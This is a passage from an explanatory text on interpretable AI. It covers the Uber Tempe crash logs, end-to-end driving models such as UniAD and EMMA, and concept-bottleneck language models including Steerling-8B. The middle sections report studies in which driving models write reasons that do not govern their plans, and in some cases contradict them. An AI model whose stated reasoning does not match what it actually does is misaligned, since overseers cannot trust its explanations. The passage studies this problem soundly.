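In the classical design, engineers divide the work into three stages. Perception combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a list of nearby objects with their type, position and speed. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds into the future. Planning then chooses a path and speed for the car that avoid the predicted paths. An engineer can read the list of objects and check it against the camera recording.

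An Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, worked this way. On the night of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the system's logs to reconstruct what each stage had done.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber's perception stage labelled every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage used the label and the object's earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It had no default prediction for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could extend the person's observed movement as long as the label stayed the same. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

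Without those positions, the system can't work out which way something is moving:

future position = current position + speed × time

The woman was about 3 metres from the median when the system first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. At an assumed walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would cover another 7.8 metres in that time, enough to put her in the car's lane. This calculation requires only two remembered positions.

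| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Planner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Drives on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Drives on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drives on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | Drives on |
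| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drives on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drives on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer right around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

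Each new label erased her tracking history, so the system usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, so the planner did not brake for her. The car slowed slightly from 1.5 seconds onwards because of a right turn already on the route. The plan to steer around her also relied on the prediction that she was standing still. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car in the direction she was walking.

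At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system could still have stopped the car in time. Stopping within a distance d from a speed v takes an average deceleration of v²/2d. Based on the logged speeds, the car was then about 48 metres away and travelling at 19.9 metres per second, so it needed about 4.1 m/s². Uber allowed a deceleration of up to 7 m/s². Even with its limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have needed only about 42 metres to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed 8.5 m/s², more than Uber allowed.

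Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If the system still couldn't avoid the collision after that second, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

### What the logs showed

The logs let investigators distinguish several faults that look the same on video. The sensors detected the woman in time, but the perception system labeled her incorrectly. The prediction system discarded useful position data because of a hand-written rule, and another rule delayed the braking. If the car had used a monolithic network, investigators would have had only the camera recordings and the steering and braking commands. They could have rerun the network on altered scenes, but they would have had no record of how it had classified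 the woman.

The logs do not show why the perception system never settled on "pedestrian". The NTSB calls object identification "a challenging task" for any self-driving system and does not name any feature of the image or lidar data that caused the error.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, and let the system brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This supports the diagnosis, but the new version contained other changes, so the test does not show how much each repair contributed. Changing only the label to "pedestrian"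 and rerunning the old prediction and planning stages would have been closer to the corrections researchers made in the bird models.

Nobody was reading the list of objects during the drive. The operator's tablet showed the route, and the system didn't alert her when it began suppressing braking. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. Even an attentive person could have done little with a label that changed several times in two seconds. A program could have treated the changing labels as a warning and slowed the car, much as a hospital could treat disagreement between the five retinal maps as a warning about an unfamiliar scanner.

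The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated its standard system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

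### The case for training the stages together

The Tempe crash shows how a hand-designed interface can lose information. As in the eye-scan maps, a single label omits the perception system's uncertainty. Suppose the system gives an object a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being a pedestrian. A cautious planner would slow down for a 20% chance of a pedestrian, but it receives only the label "vehicle".

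The list of possible values for an intermediate output can also be too short. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the self-driving company Waymo, acknowledges that separate modules are easier to debug, but argues that the interfaces between them, which experts design around particular situations, may not suit new ones. Uber's system had no way to record that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers had seen people cross this way.

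Training each stage separately also gives it the wrong target. A perception module gets the same penalty for misplacing a parked car behind a fence as for misplacing one in the next lane, unless engineers weight the errors differently. If the whole system is trained on errors in the final path, perception improves most where its mistakes affect the driving.

*UniTeD* (2026) tested the benefit of training perception and planning together by comparing two versions of a driving system with the same kind of planner. Joint training raised the system's score by 2.8 points on a 100-point driving test. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to less lost information and fewer accumulated errors. The comparison shows that joint training helped this system, but it doesn't measure those two causes separately.

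These arguments do not rule out a readable interface. Uber repaired part of its interface by keeping the earlier positions, and engineers could pass on probabilities instead of single labels. Anticipating every kind of information a planner might need is much harder.

### UniAD's readable outputs

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) reported that most companies still used separate models for each task. It introduced UniAD, a single network that finds and tracks objects, draws a map, forecasts movement, predicts which areas will be occupied, and plans a path. Its developers wanted the benefits of joint training, but they considered going straight from sensors to a path inadequate for safety guarantees and interpretability. A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised all the other tasks around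 planning.

UniAD first combines its camera images into a grid of learned features that represents the scene from above. Its modules pass information to each other through queries, which are learned vectors that each collect information about one thing, such as a nearby car or a lane marking. The network can convert a car's query into a box with a position and a type, so an engineer can see a list of objects much like the one in a classical system.

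However, the next module does not read that list. The supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* explains that the forecasting module takes the queries themselves, together with the overhead grid of features. If q is the query for a car and D converts it into a readable box, the two designs differ as follows:

classical: forecast = F(D(q))

UniAD: forecast = F(q, overhead features)

Correcting the box in the classical design changes the forecast, but changing "vehicle" to "pedestrian" on UniAD's displayed list does not change the forecasting module's input. The query and the overhead features act as side channels like those in the bird models, although here they are a deliberate part of the design.

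The conference slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* include an example in which UniAD's detector misses an object, but its planner still directs attention to that part of the scene. A classical planner could not have responded to an object missing from its list of detected objects. This advantage also means that an engineer can't treat UniAD's list as a full account of what influenced the plan, since the car might slow down for something the list leaves out.

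The readable tasks helped during training. The slides report that tracking and mapping improved the forecasts, and that forecasts of movement and occupied areas improved the planning. But *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a competing planner that omits most of these tasks and was trained without hand-drawn 3D boxes. Its planned paths led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. So UniAD's particular set of readable tasks was not necessary for good planning, at least on this test.

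*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) notes that researchers commonly evaluate end-to-end planners on recorded drives. This open-loop test compares the planned path with what happened in the recording. It is a rather weak test because the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's developers had tested it only this way.

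### EMMA's written reasons

Waymo's EMMA replaces the separate modules with one large model built on Gemini, Google's multimodal language model. It receives camera images, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It then writes the future path as a series of coordinates, also in text. With a different prompt, the same model can list objects or describe the lanes, but it doesn't have to use those answers when planning the path.

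EMMA can also write a four-part rationale before it outputs the path. The parts are a description of the scene, a list of important objects with their coordinates, a description of what those objects are doing, and a driving decision, such as keeping the current low speed. These parts resemble the intermediate outputs of the classical stack, but they are written in sentences, and nobody had to fix the vocabulary in advance.

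Waymo generated the training rationales automatically. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the important objects, and Gemini described them. A simple algorithm then worked out the decision from the path the car took in the recording. Because each decision in the training data summarizes a known path, the model can learn to write decisions that match its paths without learning to base its paths on those decisions.

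A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on the input and the text before it. EMMA's rationale can therefore influence the path only if the model writes the rationale first. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality after training between writing the rationale first and writing the path first. They suggest that when time is short, the model could therefore write the path first and stop there.

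They also report that including the rationale improved planning. These findings could both hold if learning to write rationales improves the model's internal features, since the benefit would then remain even when the model writes the rationale last or not at all. The equal quality doesn't prove that the model ignores a rationale written first, but it does mean that a good score is weak evidence that the model used one.

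Waymo presented EMMA as research and listed several obstacles to using it in real cars. EMMA could not combine its camera images with lidar or radar, it needed more computing than conventional models, and testing it properly would require computationally intensive simulations of the sensors.

Many newer systems also give written reasons for their actions. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) describes models such as DriveVLM, whose planner follows the language model's decision, and Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 NVIDIA model that produces its reasoning and path together. The paper cites a later study of Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the images altered the model's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its written reasons stayed the same.

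### Removing or contradicting the reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its plan. They collected about 50,000 driving situations from real recordings and asked GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to explain the human driver's path in each one. They trained several versions of an image-and-language model with 7 billion parameters, some with the explanations and some without.

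The table gives scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead. In the simulation, the car follows the model's plan, but other road users do not react to the car.

| Version | Recorded drives | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons, then a path | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Writes only a path | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Writes only a path and sees no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Writes reasons, but researchers swap in a contradictory decision | 92.4 | 92.2 |
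| Writes reasons without knowing the car's speed, history or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasons, or replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one from another situation, made almost no difference to performance. Most of the performance came from the car's own speed, recent path and route, which are good predictors of where it will be three seconds later.

The model that drove without images still scored 92.9, so most situations in the test must be easy to handle by continuing the current motion. Reasoning might matter more in the rare situations where continuing would cause a crash, but these would hardly affect an average score.

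In another experiment, Song and colleagues made the car's history conflict with the reasons by mirroring its recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. They left the images and the car's current state unchanged. In every output they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for going one way and then planned a path the other way. This is stronger evidence than the equal scores, because the written reasons and the path could not both be right.

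Further training with rewards did not make the path follow from the reasoning. The training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct format for the reasoning, so a model could earn all three rewards even if its reasoning had no bearing on its path.

### Making the planner obey stated facts

Jain and colleagues tried to give the readable output a definite role. They left the weights of an existing end-to-end planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged. A separate vision-language model filled in a fact sheet for each scene, listing details such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the positions and speeds of other road users, and how far ahead the road was clear.

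The planner proposes 32 paths and normally takes the one it scores highest. Jain and colleagues added a program that removes any path that breaks one of five rules. For instance, a path fails if it crosses the stop line at a red light or comes within half a metre of another road user's predicted position. The planner then takes the highest-scoring path that remains, or its original choice if none does.

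Suppose the planner ranks a path through a junction first and a path that stops at the line second. If the fact sheet records a red light, the program removes the first path and the car stops. Changing that entry to green restores the first path, provided it breaks no other rule. Every change to the plan therefore has a recorded cause that a person can check and correct.

They also gave the same facts as extra inputs to two learned components: one that re-ranked the planner's paths, and a retrained version of the planner's final part. The scores below come from a difficult test that includes simulated situations resulting from a planner's own choices.

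| How the system uses the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Program applies the rules | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Program applies the rules to exact facts from maps and labels | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Re-ranking network receives the facts | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Retrained planner part receives the facts | 40.8 | 39.4 |

Removing the facts changed the re-ranking network's choice of path in more than a third of cases, but the path it chose was consistent with the whole fact sheet only about half the time. Neither learned component improved measurably, though Jain and colleagues describe both as weak baselines and don't rule out that other networks could use the facts well.

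The program's gain of 2.4 points could have come from changing paths in situations where the planner's first choice was bad. To test this, the researchers changed the plan in the same situations but took the next-best path without using any facts. The program scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the content of the facts may not have helped. With exact facts, the advantage over the corresponding control was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6, so accurate facts seem to be useful if a system can get them.

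The recorded causes were also often wrong. A simulator confirmed the relevant fact in only 40% of the 1,221 situations where the program changed the plan. A car can stop at the right moment because it registers a red light that isn't there, like the invented driving system that registered pedestrians as red lights. An auditor could find such an error by comparing the fact sheet with the recording.

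The largest improvement came from two networks that didn't use the facts. One predicts how each path would score, the other keeps successive plans consistent, and together they raised the score on the difficult test from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding a limit based on the stated clear distance raised it to 52.2, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On a larger set of mostly easier scenes, the same limit lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2 because it sometimes shortened a path that was already safe.

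In the few scenes of that larger set where the original planner failed, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points. But distances taken from unrelated scenes helped about as much, which suggests that stopping earlier helped whether or not the stated distance was right.

Rules can also work well when the facts are reliable. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything around it, scored 56.6 on the difficult test. Published scores for camera-based systems range from 36.9 to 56.3. These scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that getting accurate facts from the cameras is the harder problem.

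Jain and colleagues' program can respond only to the kinds of fact on the sheet, and only when the model reports them. In the researchers' tests on real images, the model missed about a third of red lights. When the model misses a light, the program finds no broken rule, so it doesn't change the path or record a cause for anyone to check.

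## Language models with a built-in concept layer

A driving model's written reasons may have no effect on the path it plans. Some researchers have tried to give language models a readable step that the output does depend on. They add a layer of named concepts just before the model chooses each word.

### From the hidden state to the next word

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most models write one token at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a list of numbers h, the hidden state. Every token y in the model's vocabulary has its own list of weights W_y, which the model uses to compute a weighted sum of h:

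ℓ_y = h · W_y

The result ℓ_y is the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits of all the tokens into probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 5 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 98%.

A concept layer sits between the hidden state h and the output weights W. It turns h into scores for named concepts, and the logits then depend on those scores. A bird classifier only has to choose among 200 species, while a language model may have to choose among 100,000 tokens. To determine every next word, the concepts would have to cover everything people write about, plus grammar and style.

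### Sorting texts into categories

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues began with an easier task, sorting texts into categories. They used film and Yelp reviews (positive or negative), news stories (4 topics) and encyclopedia entries (14 types).

They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each category, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and got between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. To label the texts, they used a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into a vector. A concept's score for a text is the product of their vectors, so it is high when their meanings are similar. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours, while asking a language model about each concept took 8.8 hours for just 1,000 texts per dataset.

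These scores contain mistakes, so the researchers used each text's correct category to set a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a different category. They then trained a language model with a concept layer to match the corrected scores, and added a linear label predictor that uses only a few concepts per category. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
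|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no concepts | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept model, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Concept model, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Earlier method, concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |

The correction closes nearly all of the gap, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the answer. A positive review that complains about the prices gets a zero for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative category. As with the majority-vote bird labels, a detector can match these labels best by predicting the category first.

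Sun and colleagues also claim that their model clearly beats the earlier method even without the correction, but their figures show it ahead only on the news stories. The earlier method was also at a disadvantage because its cost limited it to 1,000 labelled texts per dataset.

To test whether the concepts match their names, the researchers showed crowdworkers a concept and the texts with the highest scores for it. The workers rated the match 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 2.75 for the earlier method, though the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. They also tended to prefer the new model's explanations of individual answers. The match ratings cover only the highest-scoring texts, so they show little about what a middling score means.

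The results of removing a concept are less favorable. Deleting "overpriced" from the Yelp model changed its prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, did describe something as overpriced. The rest may be the judging model's mistakes, or the "overpriced" score may have partly tracked whether a review was negative in general, which the corrected labels would make more likely.

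### Adding unnamed units to write text

To build a model that writes text, Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model from Meta. They used the dataset categories as the concepts, so the news model had four: world, sport, business and technology. Knowing that a story is about sport isn't enough to choose its next word, so they added unnamed units alongside the concepts, and the final layer computes the logits from both.

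The unnamed units are a side channel that could learn the topic as well, leaving the "sport" score with little influence. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to guess the category from the unnamed units alone. At the same time, they trained the units to leave that classifier with equal probabilities for every category. This is adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn to work against each other. The full loss is

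L = L_concept + L_token + L_confuse + L_guess + λR

L_concept measures errors in the concepts, and L_token measures errors in the next token. L_guess measures the classifier's errors, and L_confuse is low when the classifier's guesses are evenly spread. R keeps the weights from concepts to tokens few and small.

To test steering, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had another model classify the text. The table gives the percentage of texts classified in the intended category.

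| Training | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Without it | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7 |

The adversarial training makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random. That is fair for the film reviews, but for the news stories and encyclopedia entries, steering without it was at least twice as good as chance.

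Fluency fell somewhat. Sun and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity on Yelp reviews was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model trained on the same texts. On film reviews, adversarial training raised it from 59 to 116. The researchers consider such differences minor because garbled text reaches about 500.

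They also built a chatbot with four named units, two for whether the user's request is harmful and two for whether the reply is. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time.

With at most 14 named concepts, the model must still rely mostly on its unnamed units to choose words. Training removes from those units only what a linear classifier can find, so they could still encode the topic in a nonlinear form. A reader can learn the topic or tone of a text from the concept scores, but little about why the model chose a particular word.

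### A list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, tried to name far more of the concepts a language model uses. In February 2026, it released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' technical report from that June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens. The report's measurements are the company's own.

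No concept list of the right size existed, so Guide Labs made one from the kind of text it planned to train on. Mistral Small, an open language model, wrote short tags for 44 million passages. Software sorted about 14 million different tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. Mistral Small also named the clusters. The final list has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics such as "Fire behavior and resistance", along with about 80 labels for tone. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

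The company checked some of the names with people. It showed them the words that are unusually common in a concept's passages and asked whether those words formed a recognisable idea. The words did in 55% of responses and clearly did not in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people gave names written by Mistral Small a rating of 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50. These results support the names as descriptions of the labelled passages, but they don't test what Steerling-8B's own detectors respond to.

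### Known, discovered and residual parts

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 positions instead of strictly one token after another. The last step is the same as in an ordinary language model, though, because a hidden state still has to become a set of logits. The concept layer first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ, and the known part k̂ is the sum of all the products kᵢKᵢ. The discovered part û is computed the same way from 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels or names. The residual ε is whatever is left over. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones at each position.

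Because a logit is a weighted sum of the hidden state, it splits the same way. The contribution of known concept i to token y is

kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y)

In an invented example, the model has to complete "The lawyer filed a …" with either "motion" or "nail". The match is the product Kᵢ · W_y.

| Part | Score | Match with "motion" | Contribution | Match with "nail" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
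| Court procedure (known) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Manicures (known) | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.5 | – | 0.9 |
| Logit | | | 5.0 | | 1.0 |

The model writes "motion", and the table shows that "Court procedure" was the main reason at this last step.

Guide Labs measures how much of a logit comes from the concepts by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

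concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

For "motion", the known concepts add up to 3.5, so the share is (3.5 + 1.0) / 5.0 = 90%. Guide Labs reports an average of 87.6% for Steerling-8B, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

That figure combines the named concepts with the unnamed ones. In the example, the named concepts account for only 70%, and a model could reach 87.6% with a much smaller named part. The formula also drops the signs of the contributions. If the named concepts contributed 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the share would be 95%, although the residual would supply half of the final logit of 2. A contribution that is the same for every token, like the score for a black body in the blackbird example, also counts towards the share, although it doesn't affect which token the model picks.

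### How the parts are trained

Guide Labs adds up four losses. The first measures how well the model fills in the hidden tokens.

The second compares the concept scores with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its scores for the individual tokens:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

where k₁ to k_n are the concept's scores at the passage's n tokens. With scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. One high score anywhere in the passage is enough to satisfy the label, so the label does not teach the model which words express the concept.

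The third loss trains the discovered part to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correct known concepts. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones. Training also randomly drops some of the residual to reduce the model's reliance on it.

Early in training the concept scores are poor, so Guide Labs often replaces them with the correct labels, and does this less often as training goes on. In a small test model, stopping the replacement entirely during the main training badly damaged the link between concepts and words. The damage would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks, because there was no visible effect on language ability. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept boosts most fit the concept's name. The rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with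 about 3.7 when half of the replacements continued.

### Benchmark scores and the effect of size

The table shows Guide Labs' comparison of its model with others of similar size. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
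|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 70.3 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 76.0 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 75.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 79.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 81.2 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 67.3 |

The company says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, although the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That is roughly right for the group, but Steerling-8B is almost 16 points behind OLMo 2 and 10 behind LLaDA, which also learns by filling in hidden tokens. The other models are old by 2026 standards. They also had different training data, so the table can't show how much the concept layer lowers scores.

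A better test is to train the same network with and without the layer. Guide Labs did this at several sizes, for both ordinary next-token models and its own design, and concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant as models grow. One reason is that the concept list stays the same length while the rest of the network grows. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest test model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's.

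The company describes these experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing, but among the test models with concepts, the largest planned computing budget was only about 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computing as the largest of these models, and the company compares it with other developers' models rather than with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer. The conclusion is plausible, but for a model the size of Steerling-8B it is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments.

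Guide Labs also claims that larger models are easier to interpret. It measures this by the concept loss, the correlation between the known and discovered parts, the concept share, and the judge's rating of each concept's favoured words. In the small models, all four improved with more computing. Steerling-8B came close to the predictions, with a concept share of 87.6% (predicted 91.9%) and a rating of 3.77 (predicted 3.87).

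Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence of accurate concept detection than it looks. The figure appears to be an average over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If 8 were present, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0022.

In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training, the known and discovered parts also became much more correlated, a problem that had not appeared in the small models. Guide Labs attributes this to a schedule that hid too many tokens and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept scores. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a revised method reduced the correlation by 19%.

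### Steering towards a concept

Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and every layer after it. The company tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

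| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering in the finished model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering brought out a concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text read worse. About a third of the concepts did not respond at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of added vectors during training. The company then briefly trained the model to raise a concept's score when that concept's vector was added, and to make words typical of the concept more likely.

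Steering improved, but its combined score is still no better than a simple prompt's. The prompt was tested on the model before its extra training, so it might score higher on the finished model. The judge was Mistral Small, which also generated the tags and concept names, so it might rate text as matching a concept more readily than a person would.

Suppressing a concept is harder than subtracting its vector, because subtraction raises the logits of tokens that point the other way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now lowers the logits only of tokens that the concept favours:

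new ℓ_v = ℓ_v − s × max(0, e_c · W_v)

where e_c is the concept's vector scaled to length 1 and s is the strength. It also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in the earlier layers. The formula alone makes certain words less likely, and whatever the model computed about publishing stays in the hidden state.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Guide Labs emphasises that its split of each logit is exact. It is exact because the residual is whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the other two parts, so it would be exact even if every concept had the wrong name. If the detectors of a finished model started giving random scores, the residual would absorb the difference and the model would write the same text. For the same reason, correcting a score affects the output only if the residual keeps its old value instead of being recalculated.

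*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), a post from the same company, described an earlier design with no residual. The model added only the known and discovered parts, so every prediction had to go through concepts. The post reported accuracy almost equal to that of ordinary models. But when the company later compared the two designs in a small model, removing the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the residual. It doesn't explain why the two results differ. Even without a residual, information could pass through the earlier design's unnamed discovered concepts, so predictions didn't have to go through the named ones.

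Evidence that the names matter therefore has to come from how the trained model behaves. The judge's rating of favoured words is reasonable evidence. The rating was already 3.73 before the steering training, which teaches the model which words belong to a concept, and the main training had never told it this. This suggests that many of the concept vectors push the model towards fitting words. However, the judge saw only a sample of concepts and the top tokens for each, and with a rating below 4, many could still fit loosely.

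Ismail and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from either the concept part of the hidden state or the rest of it, and the concept part worked better at every size. This shows where the information is, but Guide Labs criticises such classifiers in its own technical report because they show that information is present, not that the model uses it.

The steering results show cause and effect, since adding a vector changes the text. But the added vector is a large outside intervention, and a model can respond to it without using the concept much when it writes normally. A more direct test would train a second model with the concept names shuffled among the passages. If its benchmark scores and concept share were just as high, those figures could not be used to judge the names, as was the case with the random strings in image models.

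### The computation before the concept layer

Steerling-8B has 32 layers, and the concept layer comes after all of them. By then the network has done most of the computation that determines its output. Suppose a bank asks such a model whether to approve a loan, and it answers "No". The concept layer might show large contributions from "Consumer credit" and "Refusals". It would not show whether the applicant's income or home address had led to the refusal, because earlier layers had already combined the two.

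Guide Labs' own example has the same limitation. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends spreading the money. The top concepts are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". They describe the subject and style of the answer well, but they would probably be much the same if the model had recommended buying only the one stock. The company acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe what passages are about.

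Guide Labs accepts part of the objection, describing its guarantee as "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". It partly addresses the objection by tracing each concept back to the prompt with a method called integrated gradients. The method starts from the vector that stands for a hidden word and moves in small steps to the vector of the actual word. At each step it measures how sensitive the concept's score is to the change, and the total is that word's contribution. Ismail and colleagues combine these word contributions with the concept contributions to get a chain from prompt words to concepts to output words.

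For the loan, the chain might show that the applicant's street name raised the score for "Refusals", which would be a useful warning. Steerling-8B also has a sensible starting point for the method, because words were hidden throughout its training. The steps in between are less natural, because they blend two vectors and the model was never trained on blends.

Still, the chain leaves out everything between the prompt and the concept layer. It could show that the street name mattered without showing whether the model used it to guess the applicant's income, ethnicity or risk of flooding. Saliency maps have the same limitation. Seeing those steps would require building named concepts into the earlier layers too, or searching those layers for features after training.

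## Describing an image in words and reasoning from the description

Guide Labs drew up a list of 33,732 concepts, but its model still relied partly on numbers with no concept name attached. Ordinary language can express far more than a fixed list, so some systems use plain text as the layer between perception and reasoning. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, describes a picture in words. A text-only language model then answers a question from that description. People can read, check and edit this intermediate representation.

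### A description that left out the rug

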